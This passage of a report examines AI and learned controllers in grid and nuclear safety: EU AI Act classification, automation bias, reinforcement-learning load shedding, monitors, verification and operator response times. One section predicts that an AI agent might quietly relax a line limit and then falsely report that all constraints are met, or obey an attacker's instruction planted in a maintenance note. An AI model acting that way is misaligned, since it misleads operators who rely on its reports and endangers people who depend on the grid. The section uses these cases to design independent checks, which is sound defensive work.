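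The Commission also reads "safety component" narrowly. To qualify, a system has to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against dangers that would injure people or damage property. It can do this by detecting a dangerous situation or a need for maintenance, by preventing, limiting or mitigating harm, or by supervising another safety system. One of the Commission's examples, AI that triggers a safe stop when a dangerous condition occurs, describes a learned trip well.

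Under the draft, an assessor should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A machine-learned trip backed by a conventional relay might then escape the high-risk category. That would give companies a useful reason to keep the relay, but the relay would provide little protection if both devices relied on the same faulty sensor. The draft does not specify how independent the backup has to be.

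Several of the systems this report covers fall outside the category. It excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production, because separate treaties and laws govern nuclear power, though it may include AI in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant. The gas category does not cover oil pipelines. Railway systems also fall outside the category, but may be high-risk under the EU's product-safety laws.

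The Act's general definition of a safety component is wider than this list of protective functions. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that a component can also qualify because its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The electricity examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, some of which are listed below, leave little room for a component to qualify this way.

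| AI system in an electricity company | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures | Yes |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage, as one of several precautions | No |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example at 15-minute intervals, under human supervision | No |
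| Forecasts demand, with separate systems handling safety | No |

It is very hard to distinguish detecting anomalies to support an operator's decision from detecting them for an operator to check. The Commission insists elsewhere that human involvement does not change a system's classification, so a developer cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to approve its output. Yet it excludes the outage warning partly because the system only adds to the operator's options and does not act. A wrong warning does not itself create an outage, as the Commission argues, but an operator who believes it may switch load onto the wrong line.

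The Commission excludes the imbalance forecast because its link to harm is not direct, although it accepts that an error in the forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt supply. This part of the draft therefore offers little protection against advice steering people's decisions.

### What the Act requires, and when

Article 14 of the Act concerns human oversight. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to:

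- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

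None of this requires a person to approve each action, and a human on the loop may be enough. The Act is therefore compatible with fast automation, but it leaves open what "effectively" means when the action is over before anyone can read the display. If an operator uses the stop button to halt a controller that regulates grid voltage, something else has to regulate it, so the designer needs to decide in advance what takes over.

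These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for infrastructure systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law regulates, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law also adds Article 6(1a), which narrows the meaning of "safety component". Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* lists this change as applying from August 2028.

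The Commission opened its draft guidelines to public comment until 23 July 2026, and even the final version will not be binding. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the Act will not cover systems in use before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Grid equipment often stays in service for decades, so a learned controller that a private company installs next year could run for a long time without any duty under Article 14.

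### When approval is only nominal

Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that the person makes the decision. People may follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence, a tendency psychologists call "automation bias." It causes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong recommendation.

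*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested how people respond when a computer aid makes mistakes. Students in a simulated flying task had to watch a set of gauges, which were always right, and respond to certain events. Some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, the students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it.

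Experiments with professionals are more informative than those with students, who have little at stake in a laboratory. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator. In one flight, the automated system reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed the engine running normally. The pilots overwhelmingly shut the engine down, although they also said that such a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other information.

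In this shutdown decision, a trained person was in the loop and mostly confirmed the machine's mistake. However, this is one event in a cockpit, where a real fire would demand quick action. A control-room operator considering whether to disconnect a plant may have several minutes to consult colleagues. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that a wrong warning is harmless because somebody will check it.

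Loss of skill makes the problem worse over time. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains that automation takes over the routine work through which operators learn how a plant behaves. It then returns control to them when something unusual has happened, which is when they need the most skill. CISA and its partners list the same danger. It weakens their advice on fallbacks, because a company that plans to return to manual operation when its AI fails needs staff who have recently operated the plant by hand.

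Operators can also approve proposals they do not understand. A machine-learning controller might propose disconnecting a power line because of a pattern across thousands of measurements, and the operator may have no practical way to check it. Software that explains AI decisions could help, but the agencies consider it an open question whether these tools are adequate for industrial control.

Ben Green takes the objection furthest in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do the oversight expected of them. Worse, he argues, having a person involved makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts blame away from the institutions that chose them. He would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. His subject is government decisions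 about individuals, but the test carries over easily to grid companies, which could be asked how many bad recommendations their operators catch.

### Choosing what to approve

The usual reply is to ask for approval less often. A rough calculation shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a machine's proposal is wrong, *d* the chance that the operator catches a wrong one, and *r* the chance that the operator blocks a sound one by mistake. If *H* is the harm from a wrong action, *L* the loss from blocking a sound one, and *C* the average cost of waiting for an answer, approval is worth having when:

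p × d × H > (1 − p) × r × L + C

Suppose a controller makes 10,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. If operators catch 35 per cent of the wrong proposals, as the students did, they stop 17 or 18. If they also block 1 per cent of the sound proposals, they stop about 100 of those. Even if waiting does no harm, requiring operators' approval is then worthwhile only where a wrong action does at least about six times as much harm as blocking a sound one. If operators caught 90 per cent of the wrong proposals, the ratio would fall to a little over two.

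These figures are invented apart from the 35 per cent, but they show where a person is most useful. Disconnecting a steam plant to relieve a mild overload is hard to undo, while waiting ten minutes may do little harm. An operator who reviews hundreds of small, reversible battery adjustments a day will achieve nothing and may get used to pressing "approve".

Training can help operators catch a larger share of bad proposals. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), using a simulated process-control task that is closer to control-room work than flying is. A computer aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and the researchers recorded how much of the underlying data each participant looked at before accepting its advice. Participants who had seen the aid fail occasionally during training checked more thoroughly, but they still did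 not check everything they needed to and were still at risk of following wrong advice. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the study had so few participants.

Exposing operators to actual failures seems a better remedy than making them aware of over-reliance, as Article 14 requires, since the pilots in the simulator already knew that a message alone was not enough. Companies could also keep measuring how many errors operators miss. Airport security staff occasionally see fictitious images of weapons among the real X-rays, which keeps them alert and shows how many they miss. A control room could insert false proposals in the same way, provided a separate system stopped them from reaching the equipment.

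Another reply is to have a person decide before or after the shutdown, when there is time. When a dispatcher enables a remedial action scheme because a line is out for maintenance, the dispatcher is in effect approving a shutdown that may happen later that day. The dispatcher can take into account the weather, the work under way and the state of neighbouring plants, and the approval can lapse when the maintenance ends. This approval is more specific than a relay setting from three years ago, and it does not require anyone to react in a tenth of a second. After a trip, a person can decide whether to restore the equipment, as the lockout relay on a large transformer already requires.

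Advocates of human approval have to exempt actions that must happen within milliseconds, but they can do so without abandoning their argument. When a relay detects a short circuit, even an operator who never made a mistake would respond after the damage was done, whereas an unnecessary trip on a lightly loaded grid may only take one line out of service for a few seconds. Neither the agencies nor the EU ask for a person to approve such a trip. The case for approval is much stronger for manual load shedding, for disconnecting a plant that is not in immediate danger, and for restoring equipment after a trip, because the operator may have time to think and information that the machine lacks.

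## The case for letting learned systems and AI agents act

Some emergencies happen too fast for an operator to approve a response and vary too much for one written rule to handle well. On a hot afternoon, a short circuit can stall thousands of air conditioners, and the current they draw can hold the area's voltage down for several seconds after relays have cleared the fault. Disconnecting some customers lets the voltage recover, but how many to disconnect and where depends on the location of the fault, the weather and which power stations are running.

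Grid companies often use under-voltage load shedding, in which relays disconnect preset blocks of customers when voltage stays below a threshold for a preset time. Each relay responds to its own measurement. *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mukherjee, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that this lack of coordination usually cuts off more load than necessary. There are too many situations for planners to write a better rule for each one. Choosing whether to disconnect load at each of 34 places gives about 17 billion combinations, even before accounting for timing or the state of the rest of the grid.

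Written rules also go out of date. In places with many solar panels, such as Vermont, some local circuits at times send power into the grid instead of drawing it. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) points out that a load-shedding relay on such a circuit can disconnect generation by mistake and worsen the shortage.

This example is as much an argument for better rules as for learned systems. A relay could check which way the power is flowing before it opens. Engineers can also build adaptive schemes that cut more load when frequency is falling faster, without training a model. The argument for a learned controller is stronger where dozens of actions in different places affect one another within seconds.

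The argument for AI agents concerns slower work. Zhang and colleagues observe that wind and solar power force dispatchers to revise their plans more often, and that the number of licensed dispatchers cannot grow as fast as the workload. They would have an agent handle the decisions around the calculations, such as which problem to solve and what to do when a problem has no solution.

### A learned load-shedding controller, step by step

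Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Google spent several years training controllers for the stalled-motor emergency. Hossain, Yin and colleagues (2022) describe one in *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It runs on a simulated test grid with 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet.

The controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Its input is 180 numbers: the voltage at 142 buses, the share of load still connected at the 34 buses where it can disconnect customers, and four numbers about the fault, including its location and duration. A simulator supplies the fault details exactly. On a real grid, other equipment would have to estimate them within a fraction of a second and would sometimes be wrong.

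The output, called the action, is the share of load to disconnect at each of the 34 buses, from zero to 20 per cent. The controller can repeat the action at every step, so it could disconnect all the load at a bus in about half a second.

The reward is the score that training tries to raise. In simplified form, the score for each step is:

reward = − c₁ × voltage shortfall − c₂ × load disconnected − c₃ × invalid actions

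An invalid action is an attempt to disconnect load where none remains. The researchers measure the shortfall against a target that rises with time:

| Time since relays cleared the fault | Target voltage, as a share of normal |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.33 s | 70% |
| 0.33 to 0.5 s | 80% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 s | 90% |
| After 1.5 s | 95% |

If any monitored voltage is still clearly below 95 per cent after four seconds, a large fixed penalty replaces the sum.

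Suppose a bus is at 86 per cent of normal voltage one second after the fault clears. It is 4 percentage points below the target, so the controller receives a penalty of 0.04 × c₁. Disconnecting more load might remove the shortfall, but adds a penalty of c₂ for each unit disconnected. Whoever chooses c₁ and c₂ therefore decides how much lost supply a faster recovery is worth. A relay engineer makes a similar choice when setting a threshold, but nobody can tell from the two weights which customers the trained controller will disconnect in a given emergency. The formula also applies the same c₂ everywhere, so the penalty for disconnecting a megawatt is the same at a hospital as at a warehouse.

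Training adjusts a neural network until its actions score well, so nobody has to supply the right action for any fault. The researchers first train the network to imitate an ordinary load-shedding rule. They then make copies with small random changes, run the copies through simulated faults, and shift the network towards the changes that scored best. Each round tries adding and subtracting 60 random changes and uses the best 30.

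This training requires many simulated emergencies, and grid simulators are slow. Hossain and colleagues therefore trained their controller mostly on a second neural network that approximates the simulator, which cut training time from about 6,500 seconds to 800. The resulting controller scored slightly worse on average than one trained on the simulator itself. They compared the two controllers only with each other, not with fixed rules.

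### Results against fixed rules

*Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, does make that comparison. It used a synthetic grid based on Texas, with more than 3,000 buses and over 50 gigawatts of peak load. The researchers trained a separate controller for each of three large centres of demand, gave the controllers extra training on the cases they had handled badly, and then trained all three together so that their actions would be coordinated. Training used 14,000 scenarios, each combining operating conditions with a fault, and testing used 56,000 others.

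In simulation, the learned controllers disconnected an average of 26 per cent less load than the existing under-voltage rule and scored better in 99.7 per cent of the test scenarios.

The 26 per cent figure is more persuasive because it measures a physical quantity that customers would notice. The 99.7 per cent figure compares total reward, which the researchers trained the controllers to maximise but the fixed rule was not designed to. The remaining 0.3 per cent is about 168 scenarios, and a safety assessor would want to know whether the controllers merely cut too much load in those cases or let the voltage collapse.

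Mukherjee and colleagues trained one central controller on faults at nine buses of a simulated 39-bus grid, then tested it on faults at other buses. After a fault at bus 16, which was not among the nine, the controller did not restore all the voltages. They attribute this to a neural network with too few adjustable parameters. Separate controllers for each area also fell short, because the controller in the area with the fault could not restore the voltage alone. Adding a trained coordinator to choose which area controllers should act solved the problem in the cases they tested, and the combined system took 2.3 hours to train instead of 5.7. Such a failure would be much harder to find on a grid of 3,000 buses than on one of 39.

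This line of work came closest to a working grid with PacifiCorp, an electricity company in the western United States. PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) reports tests with the company's models and data, including a system of 20,000 buses. Compared with current industrial practice, response time improved by about 20 per cent and the amount of generation tripped fell by 70 per cent. These inputs are more realistic than a synthetic Texas grid, but the controller was still tested only in simulation.

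### Which systems advise and which act

PNNL has described the project's purpose in different ways. PNNL (2019) presented the method as decision support for operators, while PNNL (2021) described automating both the decision and the response within seconds of a disturbance. The final report describes providing fast control actions "to system operators", and the team connected the software to a commercial grid-monitoring tool. The stalled-motor emergency allows only four seconds, and an operator would use most or all of that time reading and approving a recommendation, so the software would be useful as advice only for slower problems.

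Most proposals for AI on the grid were never tried on a power company's data. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) found that most had not gone into use after more than 30 years of research. The reasons they list include poor validation under adverse conditions, too little realistic data about rare events, and operators' distrust. Their examples of real use include forecasts of wind output 36 hours ahead and software that looks for signs of wear in equipment. They also list a Siemens product that automatically adjusts a grid as solar parks or new loads come online, though their description would fit conventional automatic control equally well.

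By late 2026, the published evidence supports roughly this picture:

| System | Role | Typical speed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective and load-shedding relays (fixed rules) | Act | Milliseconds to seconds | In use across the grid |
| Learned forecasts of demand, wind and sun | Advise | Minutes to days ahead | In use |
| Machine-learning recommendations in control rooms | Advise | Minutes | In use at some operators, such as ERCOT in Texas |
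| Learned emergency load shedding | Designed to act | A decision every 0.1 s | Simulation, and tests on one company's models and data |
| AI agents built on language models | Plan, and operate software tools | Minutes to days | Prototypes on simulators |

Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up the studies needed to connect new plants, and support operators in real time. The funding does not give these tools authority to open a breaker, and the tools that support operators only advise them.

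### How much authority an agent could have

Zhang and colleagues rule agents out of protection and the fastest frequency control. For slower work, they propose levels of authority from A0, where a company does not use an agent, to A5, where an agent runs the whole process under supervision. At A1 the agent may only read information, and at A2 it may give advice. Moving up a level requires evidence, and from A3 upwards that includes evidence from rare operating conditions. Thousands of uneventful hours would not count for much. A company would also have to retest the agent whenever its memory or tools changed.

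At the two highest levels, the company would periodically switch the agent off and check that the staff on duty could take over in time. Advocates of human approval worry that staff will lose their skills, and this check is a sensible answer. Records of the agent's performance would not show that loss, so it needs a separate test.

The framework also identifies ways an agent can fail that do not apply to a frozen controller. Suppose a line's limit is 500 megawatts and an agent cannot find a way to relieve an overload. It may raise the limit to 550, solve the easier problem and report that every constraint is satisfied. A check that relies on the agent's own version of the problem will pass the plan. An agent may also treat text it reads as a command, such as an instruction that an attacker has planted in a maintenance note. And a plan may overload a line partway through the switching, even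 if the final arrangement of open and closed breakers is safe.

Zhang and colleagues offer these as predictions, not as failures observed on a grid. The line-limit example still shows that a safety check needs its own copy of the limits, which the agent cannot edit, and must test every intermediate step.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

A learned controller can be acceptable if safety doesn't depend on it. A fixed-rule monitor, like the checking program for the battery, blocks commands outside set limits, and a simple fallback controller takes over when the learned one behaves incorrectly. Only the monitor and fallback then need a conventional safety case, and the learned controller can be judged on its usefulness.

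For load shedding, the monitor might allow a disconnection only if two separate instruments show low voltage. It might also cap the total at 15 per cent of an area's load and block any command to open certain circuits. These rules limit spurious disconnections, but a monitor that only blocks commands can't help when the controller fails to make a necessary disconnection. To cover that case, the fallback must be able to disconnect load by itself.

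Huang and colleagues use the existing load-shedding relays as the fallback. They lengthen the relays' time delay so the learned controllers act first, and the relays operate if the voltage stays low. They say some extreme cases will be very difficult, if not impossible, for learned control to cover.

The delay before the relays act is hard to choose. If voltage has to recover within four seconds and the relays need 1.5 seconds to restore it, they must start no later than 2.5 seconds after the fault clears, and earlier if more motors stall in the meantime. A short delay gives the learned controller little time to do better than the rule, but a long one leaves the relays with a worse emergency than they were set to handle, perhaps after the learned controller has already disconnected customers in the wrong places.

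Huang and colleagues included the relays in the training simulation so that the controllers could learn to work with them. This is realistic, but it means the test results measure the controllers and relays together. A controller could score well partly because the relays make up for what it fails to do, and engineers would need to rerun the tests with the relays disabled to find out.

A strict monitor can also remove the benefit of learning. If a learned controller saves load by acting before a relay would, a monitor that waits for the relay's threshold will block those early actions. Loosening the monitor means accepting disconnections that the relay would not have made. The monitor's designers then have to show that those disconnections are safe, a proof they had hoped the monitor would make unnecessary.

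Two international documents from 2024 deal with this kind of arrangement. ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses non-AI safety functions and sorts AI technology by whether engineers can assess it with existing safety standards, can assess it with additional methods, or cannot yet assess it adequately. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers how to keep automated AI systems controllable. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it stresses people's ability to observe the system's condition, the ability to transfer control to someone or something else, and verification of both by the developers. They conclude that greater autonomy is acceptable only where control can be transferred in time. In a four-second emergency, only another machine could take over in time. Neither document is binding in itself.

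### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification means proving that a system has some property for every input in a stated range, rather than testing examples. Engineers can often do this for a fixed-rule monitor with a few conditions, but for a neural network the work can grow exponentially with the network's size. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and 300 such units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Verification programs rule out most of these without checking each one, but the worst case remains very hard.

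In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and five inputs, though some of the proofs took many hours. Later programs can handle much larger networks, but often for narrower claims, such as that small changes to one particular input will not alter the output.

The PNNL controller described above would be hard to verify even though it has only two hidden layers of 32 units. It has 180 inputs and a memory of earlier steps. A proof that voltage always recovers within four seconds would have to cover 40 successive decisions and the response of the whole grid after each one. Even a complete proof would apply only to the equations used to model the grid, and real motors or solar plants may behave differently.

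The gap is wider for AI agents, because an agent's input can be any text and its language model may have billions of adjustable parameters. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, and computing and communication networks, and found that limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring was a recurring shortcoming in all of them. It is much more realistic to aim for a proof about the monitor around an agent than for one about the agent itself.

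### Why testing runs out of emergencies

Without a proof, the evidence has to come from trials. Suppose a controller handles N emergencies without a failure. If its true probability of failure is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest p for which that chance is still at least 5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / N

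The target for the gas pipeline's shutdown function is at most one failure in 1,000 emergencies. Showing that a system meets this target takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. Showing at most one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures.

A region that had ten emergencies of the relevant kind every year would need 300 years to supply 3,000. The grid would change many times in that period, and retraining the controller would restart the count. Evidence about self-driving cars accumulates faster, because a large fleet meets unusual situations every day. Even so, Dai and colleagues note, software that could make Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses was recalled in December 2025. A load-shedding controller may act only a few times a year, so a comparable flaw could stay hidden much longer.

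The same arithmetic applies to fixed rules, and no relay has a record of 3,000 voltage emergencies without a failure either. Defenders of relays have other evidence, because they can calculate hardware failure rates, test each part separately and read the rule. When a learned controller's behaviour cannot be broken down in this way, the case for it depends far more on how many whole emergencies it has handled without a failure.

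### The reply from simulation

Advocates answer that engineers can simulate thousands of emergencies, including many that no grid has yet experienced. They can choose faults near the edge of stability, where failures are most likely. Dai and colleagues recommend also searching for the worst conditions within a defined range, arguing that average performance is a weak guide when rare failures cause most of the harm. Such a search doesn't measure the failure rate, but it may find a dangerous weakness much sooner than random trials would.

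Simulation is a good answer to the shortage of trials, but it does not settle whether the trials are representative. If Huang and colleagues' controllers had restored the voltage in all 56,000 scenarios, the formula would give an upper bound of about one failure in 19,000, which falls in the range for SIL 4, the strictest safety level. Yet the operating conditions came from 1,440 hourly snapshots covering two summer months, and every run used the same model of how grid equipment behaves over time. The bound would apply to emergencies drawn from that simulation, but not to a January ice storm or to motors that behave differently from the model.

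Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model misrepresents the motors badly enough to make the controller fail in one real emergency out of ten. That possibility alone adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the expected probability of failure, which is five times the target. Another million runs on the same model would not reduce that risk. The percentages are invented, but inaccurate plant models did mislead planners before Brazil's 2023 blackout.

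The objection also applies to relay settings, which engineers choose using the same simulators, but it counts more heavily against learning because training searches for whatever scores well in the simulator, including actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong. Hossain and colleagues had a similar problem when they replaced the simulator with a neural network that approximates it. They warn that performance drops drastically when training reaches conditions that the approximation has not covered. To compensate, they had to keep updating the approximation with fresh data and soften the reward near the voltage limit. They could measure the approximation's errors by comparing it with the full simulator, but nobody has an equivalent reference for how a real grid would behave in an emergency that has never happened.

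Varying the simulator's assumptions helps. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) tests whether better estimates of demand can limit a trained and frozen controller's loss of performance when demand is more uncertain than in training. Researchers can also vary motor behaviour, measurement delays and the settings of other devices, provided they know which assumptions to vary and have realistic data for them. Cassiadoro and colleagues found such data especially scarce for protection equipment, including the remedial action schemes that might operate during the emergency.

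A company can also run a learned controller on live measurements with its outputs disconnected, a practice known as shadow mode. Because ordinary conditions are plentiful, this would show within a year how often the controller would have disconnected customers when nothing was wrong. It would show much less about missed or badly chosen disconnections in a real emergency, since the grid never responds to the controller's commands. The company could therefore support a claim about spurious disconnections long before it could support one about emergencies, which are the reason it wants the controller.

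## Whether a person could decide in time

The arguments for fixed rules and for learned controllers both depend on the claim that some emergencies leave a person no time to decide. To test this, engineers can compare the time before serious harm begins with the time a competent operator needs to respond. When a grid suddenly loses a large power station, a short calculation gives the time before customers start to lose supply.

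### How fast frequency falls

Engineers express the inertia of a grid's generators as H, the number of seconds their kinetic energy alone could supply their full rated output. If S is the combined rating of the running generators, the stored energy is H × S.

Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a machine that gives up 2 per cent of its energy slows by only about 1 per cent. This is why a 2 appears in the formula for the initial rate of fall, where f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the lost generation:

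rate of fall = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 30 gigawatts of machines running, H is 4 seconds, and a fault disconnects 1.8 gigawatts of generation:

50 × 1.8 / (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.375 Hz per second

Britain's load-shedding relays begin to operate at 48.8 Hz, 1.2 Hz below normal. If frequency falls at 0.375 Hz per second, it reaches that level in 3.2 seconds. By then the machines have given up less than 5 per cent of their stored energy, but the rest is of little use because the grid cannot keep running at much lower speeds.

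A smaller loss gives more time, though not much. MacIver, Bell and Nedd, in *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident*, work through a loss of 1 gigawatt on a grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy. Frequency falls at 0.125 Hz per second, so it would reach 48.8 Hz in just under 10 seconds if nothing slowed the fall.

### How automatic reserves buy time

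The formula describes the first moment after the loss. As frequency falls, many motors slow down and draw less power. MacIver and colleagues assume that demand drops by 2.5 per cent for each hertz that frequency falls, a figure that fitted the British records well. If demand in the example is 30 gigawatts, this effect lengthens the fall from 3.2 seconds to about 4.4 seconds.

By 48.8 Hz, the drop in demand covers half of the missing 1.8 gigawatts. Reserves have to supply at least the other 0.9 gigawatts before frequency gets that low. Britain had several kinds in 2019, all of which responded to frequency without an instruction from the control room:

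| Reserve | What sets it off | How quickly it has to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced response, mostly from batteries | Frequency moving away from 50 Hz | Starts within 0.5 s, with full output at a deviation of 0.5 Hz |
| Static primary | Frequency reaching 49.6 Hz | Within 1 s |
| Dynamic primary | Frequency moving away from 50 Hz | Starts within 2 s, with full output by 10 s |
| Static secondary | Frequency reaching 49.7 Hz | Within 30 s |
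| Dynamic secondary | Frequency moving away from 50 Hz | Full output by 30 s, held for 30 minutes |

In the example, a power station that took 10 seconds to add 0.9 gigawatts would be too late. The grid would need batteries, or another equally fast source, to slow the fall while the power stations raised their output.

Reserves can slow the fall in frequency considerably. In Britain's load-shedding event of August 2019, the same formula gives about seven seconds for the initial losses to take the grid to 48.8 Hz without reserves. The actual fall took 76 seconds, even though providers delivered only about four-fifths of the reserve they had sold and more generation disconnected during the fall. An operator might do something useful in 76 seconds, but would have that long only because automatic equipment had already acted.

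### Less rotating plant, less time

Wind farms, solar parks and batteries normally add little inertia. If they replace half of the rotating machines in the example, the stored energy falls from 120 to 60 gigawatt-seconds. After the same loss, frequency then falls at 0.75 Hz per second and reaches the load-shedding threshold in 1.6 seconds.

Low inertia can also be a problem for automatic equipment. According to NERC's *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and BPS Reliability Needs*, faster reserves may become crucial on some grids as frequency drops more quickly. In *Impact of Low Inertia and High Distributed Generation* (2021), Gordon, McGarry and colleagues simulated the British grid and found that automatic load shedding can become less effective as inertia falls and small local generators become more common.

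A relay could act sooner by responding to the rate at which frequency falls instead of waiting for it to reach a threshold. Gutiérrez-Florensa, Sanniti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical and Experimental Limitations of RoCoF Estimation* that disturbances are becoming more severe on low-inertia grids, where such measurements matter most. But measuring the rate also takes time. If the relay averages over half a second so that a distorted signal does not cause a false reading, frequency falls another 0.375 Hz in the meantime, almost a third of the distance to 48.8 Hz. Averaging over a shorter period would save time but make a spurious trip more likely.

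### What an operator has to do

A control-room operator has to notice the problem, work out what has happened, choose a response, make sure of having the authority to order it, and carry it out. Review is possible only if these steps together take less time than the emergency allows:

notice + diagnose + choose + obtain authority + act < time available

Research on driving suggests how quickly people can make a very simple decision. Marc Green's review *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000) estimated that a surprised driver takes about 1.5 seconds to start braking. The driver can see the obstacle, knows the right response and has a foot near the pedal. Even this reaction would take nearly half of the 3.2 seconds in the grid example, and an operator would also have to find out which power station had disconnected and whether others were about to follow.

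Trained staff can act quickly when the response is routine. In August 2019, the British control room began calling on slower reserve plants as early as 30 seconds into the event, according to MacIver and colleagues. Those plants had up to 20 minutes to respond, so they could help with recovery but could not be relied on to stop the initial fall in frequency.

Getting permission need not take any time during an emergency, because a company can authorize the operator on duty in writing beforehand to cut off customers without calling a manager. But the order still has to reach whoever opens the breakers. Britain's Grid Code gives local network companies five minutes to carry out an instruction to reduce demand, which is fast enough for a shortage that develops over an hour but not for one that develops in seconds.

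Operators have more time for many other grid decisions. When the flow on a critical line exceeds a limit that protects against a cascade, North American standards give them at most 30 minutes to bring it back within the limit. They can use that time to compare options, call a neighbouring control room and ask a power station to change its output. However, the 30 minutes only limit how long the grid may stay exposed to another fault, which may come in the first minute.

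### The half-hour rule in nuclear plants

A reactor's automatic trip stops the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so pumps must keep cooling it. Most of the argument about whether operators have time to decide therefore concerns what happens after the trip.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for all fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. A company's analysis of the accidents its plant is designed to withstand should not normally rely on an operator to start, adjust or stop a safety system in that time. According to ONR's guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the association of western European regulators also says 30 minutes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and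 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

The guide divides the sequence into stages that a designer can check. Suppose an alarm sounds one minute after a fault, an operator needs five minutes to start the emergency cooling, and cooling has to begin within 40 minutes. The designer allows 30 minutes for detecting the fault, diagnosing it and planning the response:

1 + 30 + 5 = 36 minutes

The design passes with four minutes to spare. If tests showed that the staff needed 38 minutes to diagnose this fault, the designer would have to use 38 instead of 30, and the design would fail. The company could then make the cooling start automatically. It might also be able to change the plant so that it stays safe for longer, for instance by installing a bigger tank of cooling water that feeds the reactor on its own.

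The rule's thirty minutes is a margin that forces designers to provide enough automatic protection. The reasoning is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency starts, when they are under stress, do not yet understand the situation and face a large number of alarms. ONR says that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long people take, so it is not proof that operators need half an hour.

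The exceptions show that the right figure depends on the task. ONR would accept a much shorter time for a crane driver who is already controlling the load, hears a clear alarm and only has to stop the crane. Its guidance also lets companies use realistic estimates of operators' response times when they calculate the probability of an accident. For accidents beyond those the plant is designed to withstand, companies may claim that operators would act early, but ONR wants inspectors to treat such claims with considerable caution.

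ONR's rule also allows operators to act early. They should be able to start a safety system before it starts by itself, and to help if it fails. But they should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the plant's instruments still show a need for it. The operators at Three Mile Island did something very close to this when they cut back the emergency cooling, which ONR's rule would not have allowed.

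That restriction can also slow down an operator who has correctly recognised that the automatic system is responding to a false signal. Designers therefore need to keep false signals rare. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft that would replace the 2014 edition, says they should minimise spurious starts of safety systems.

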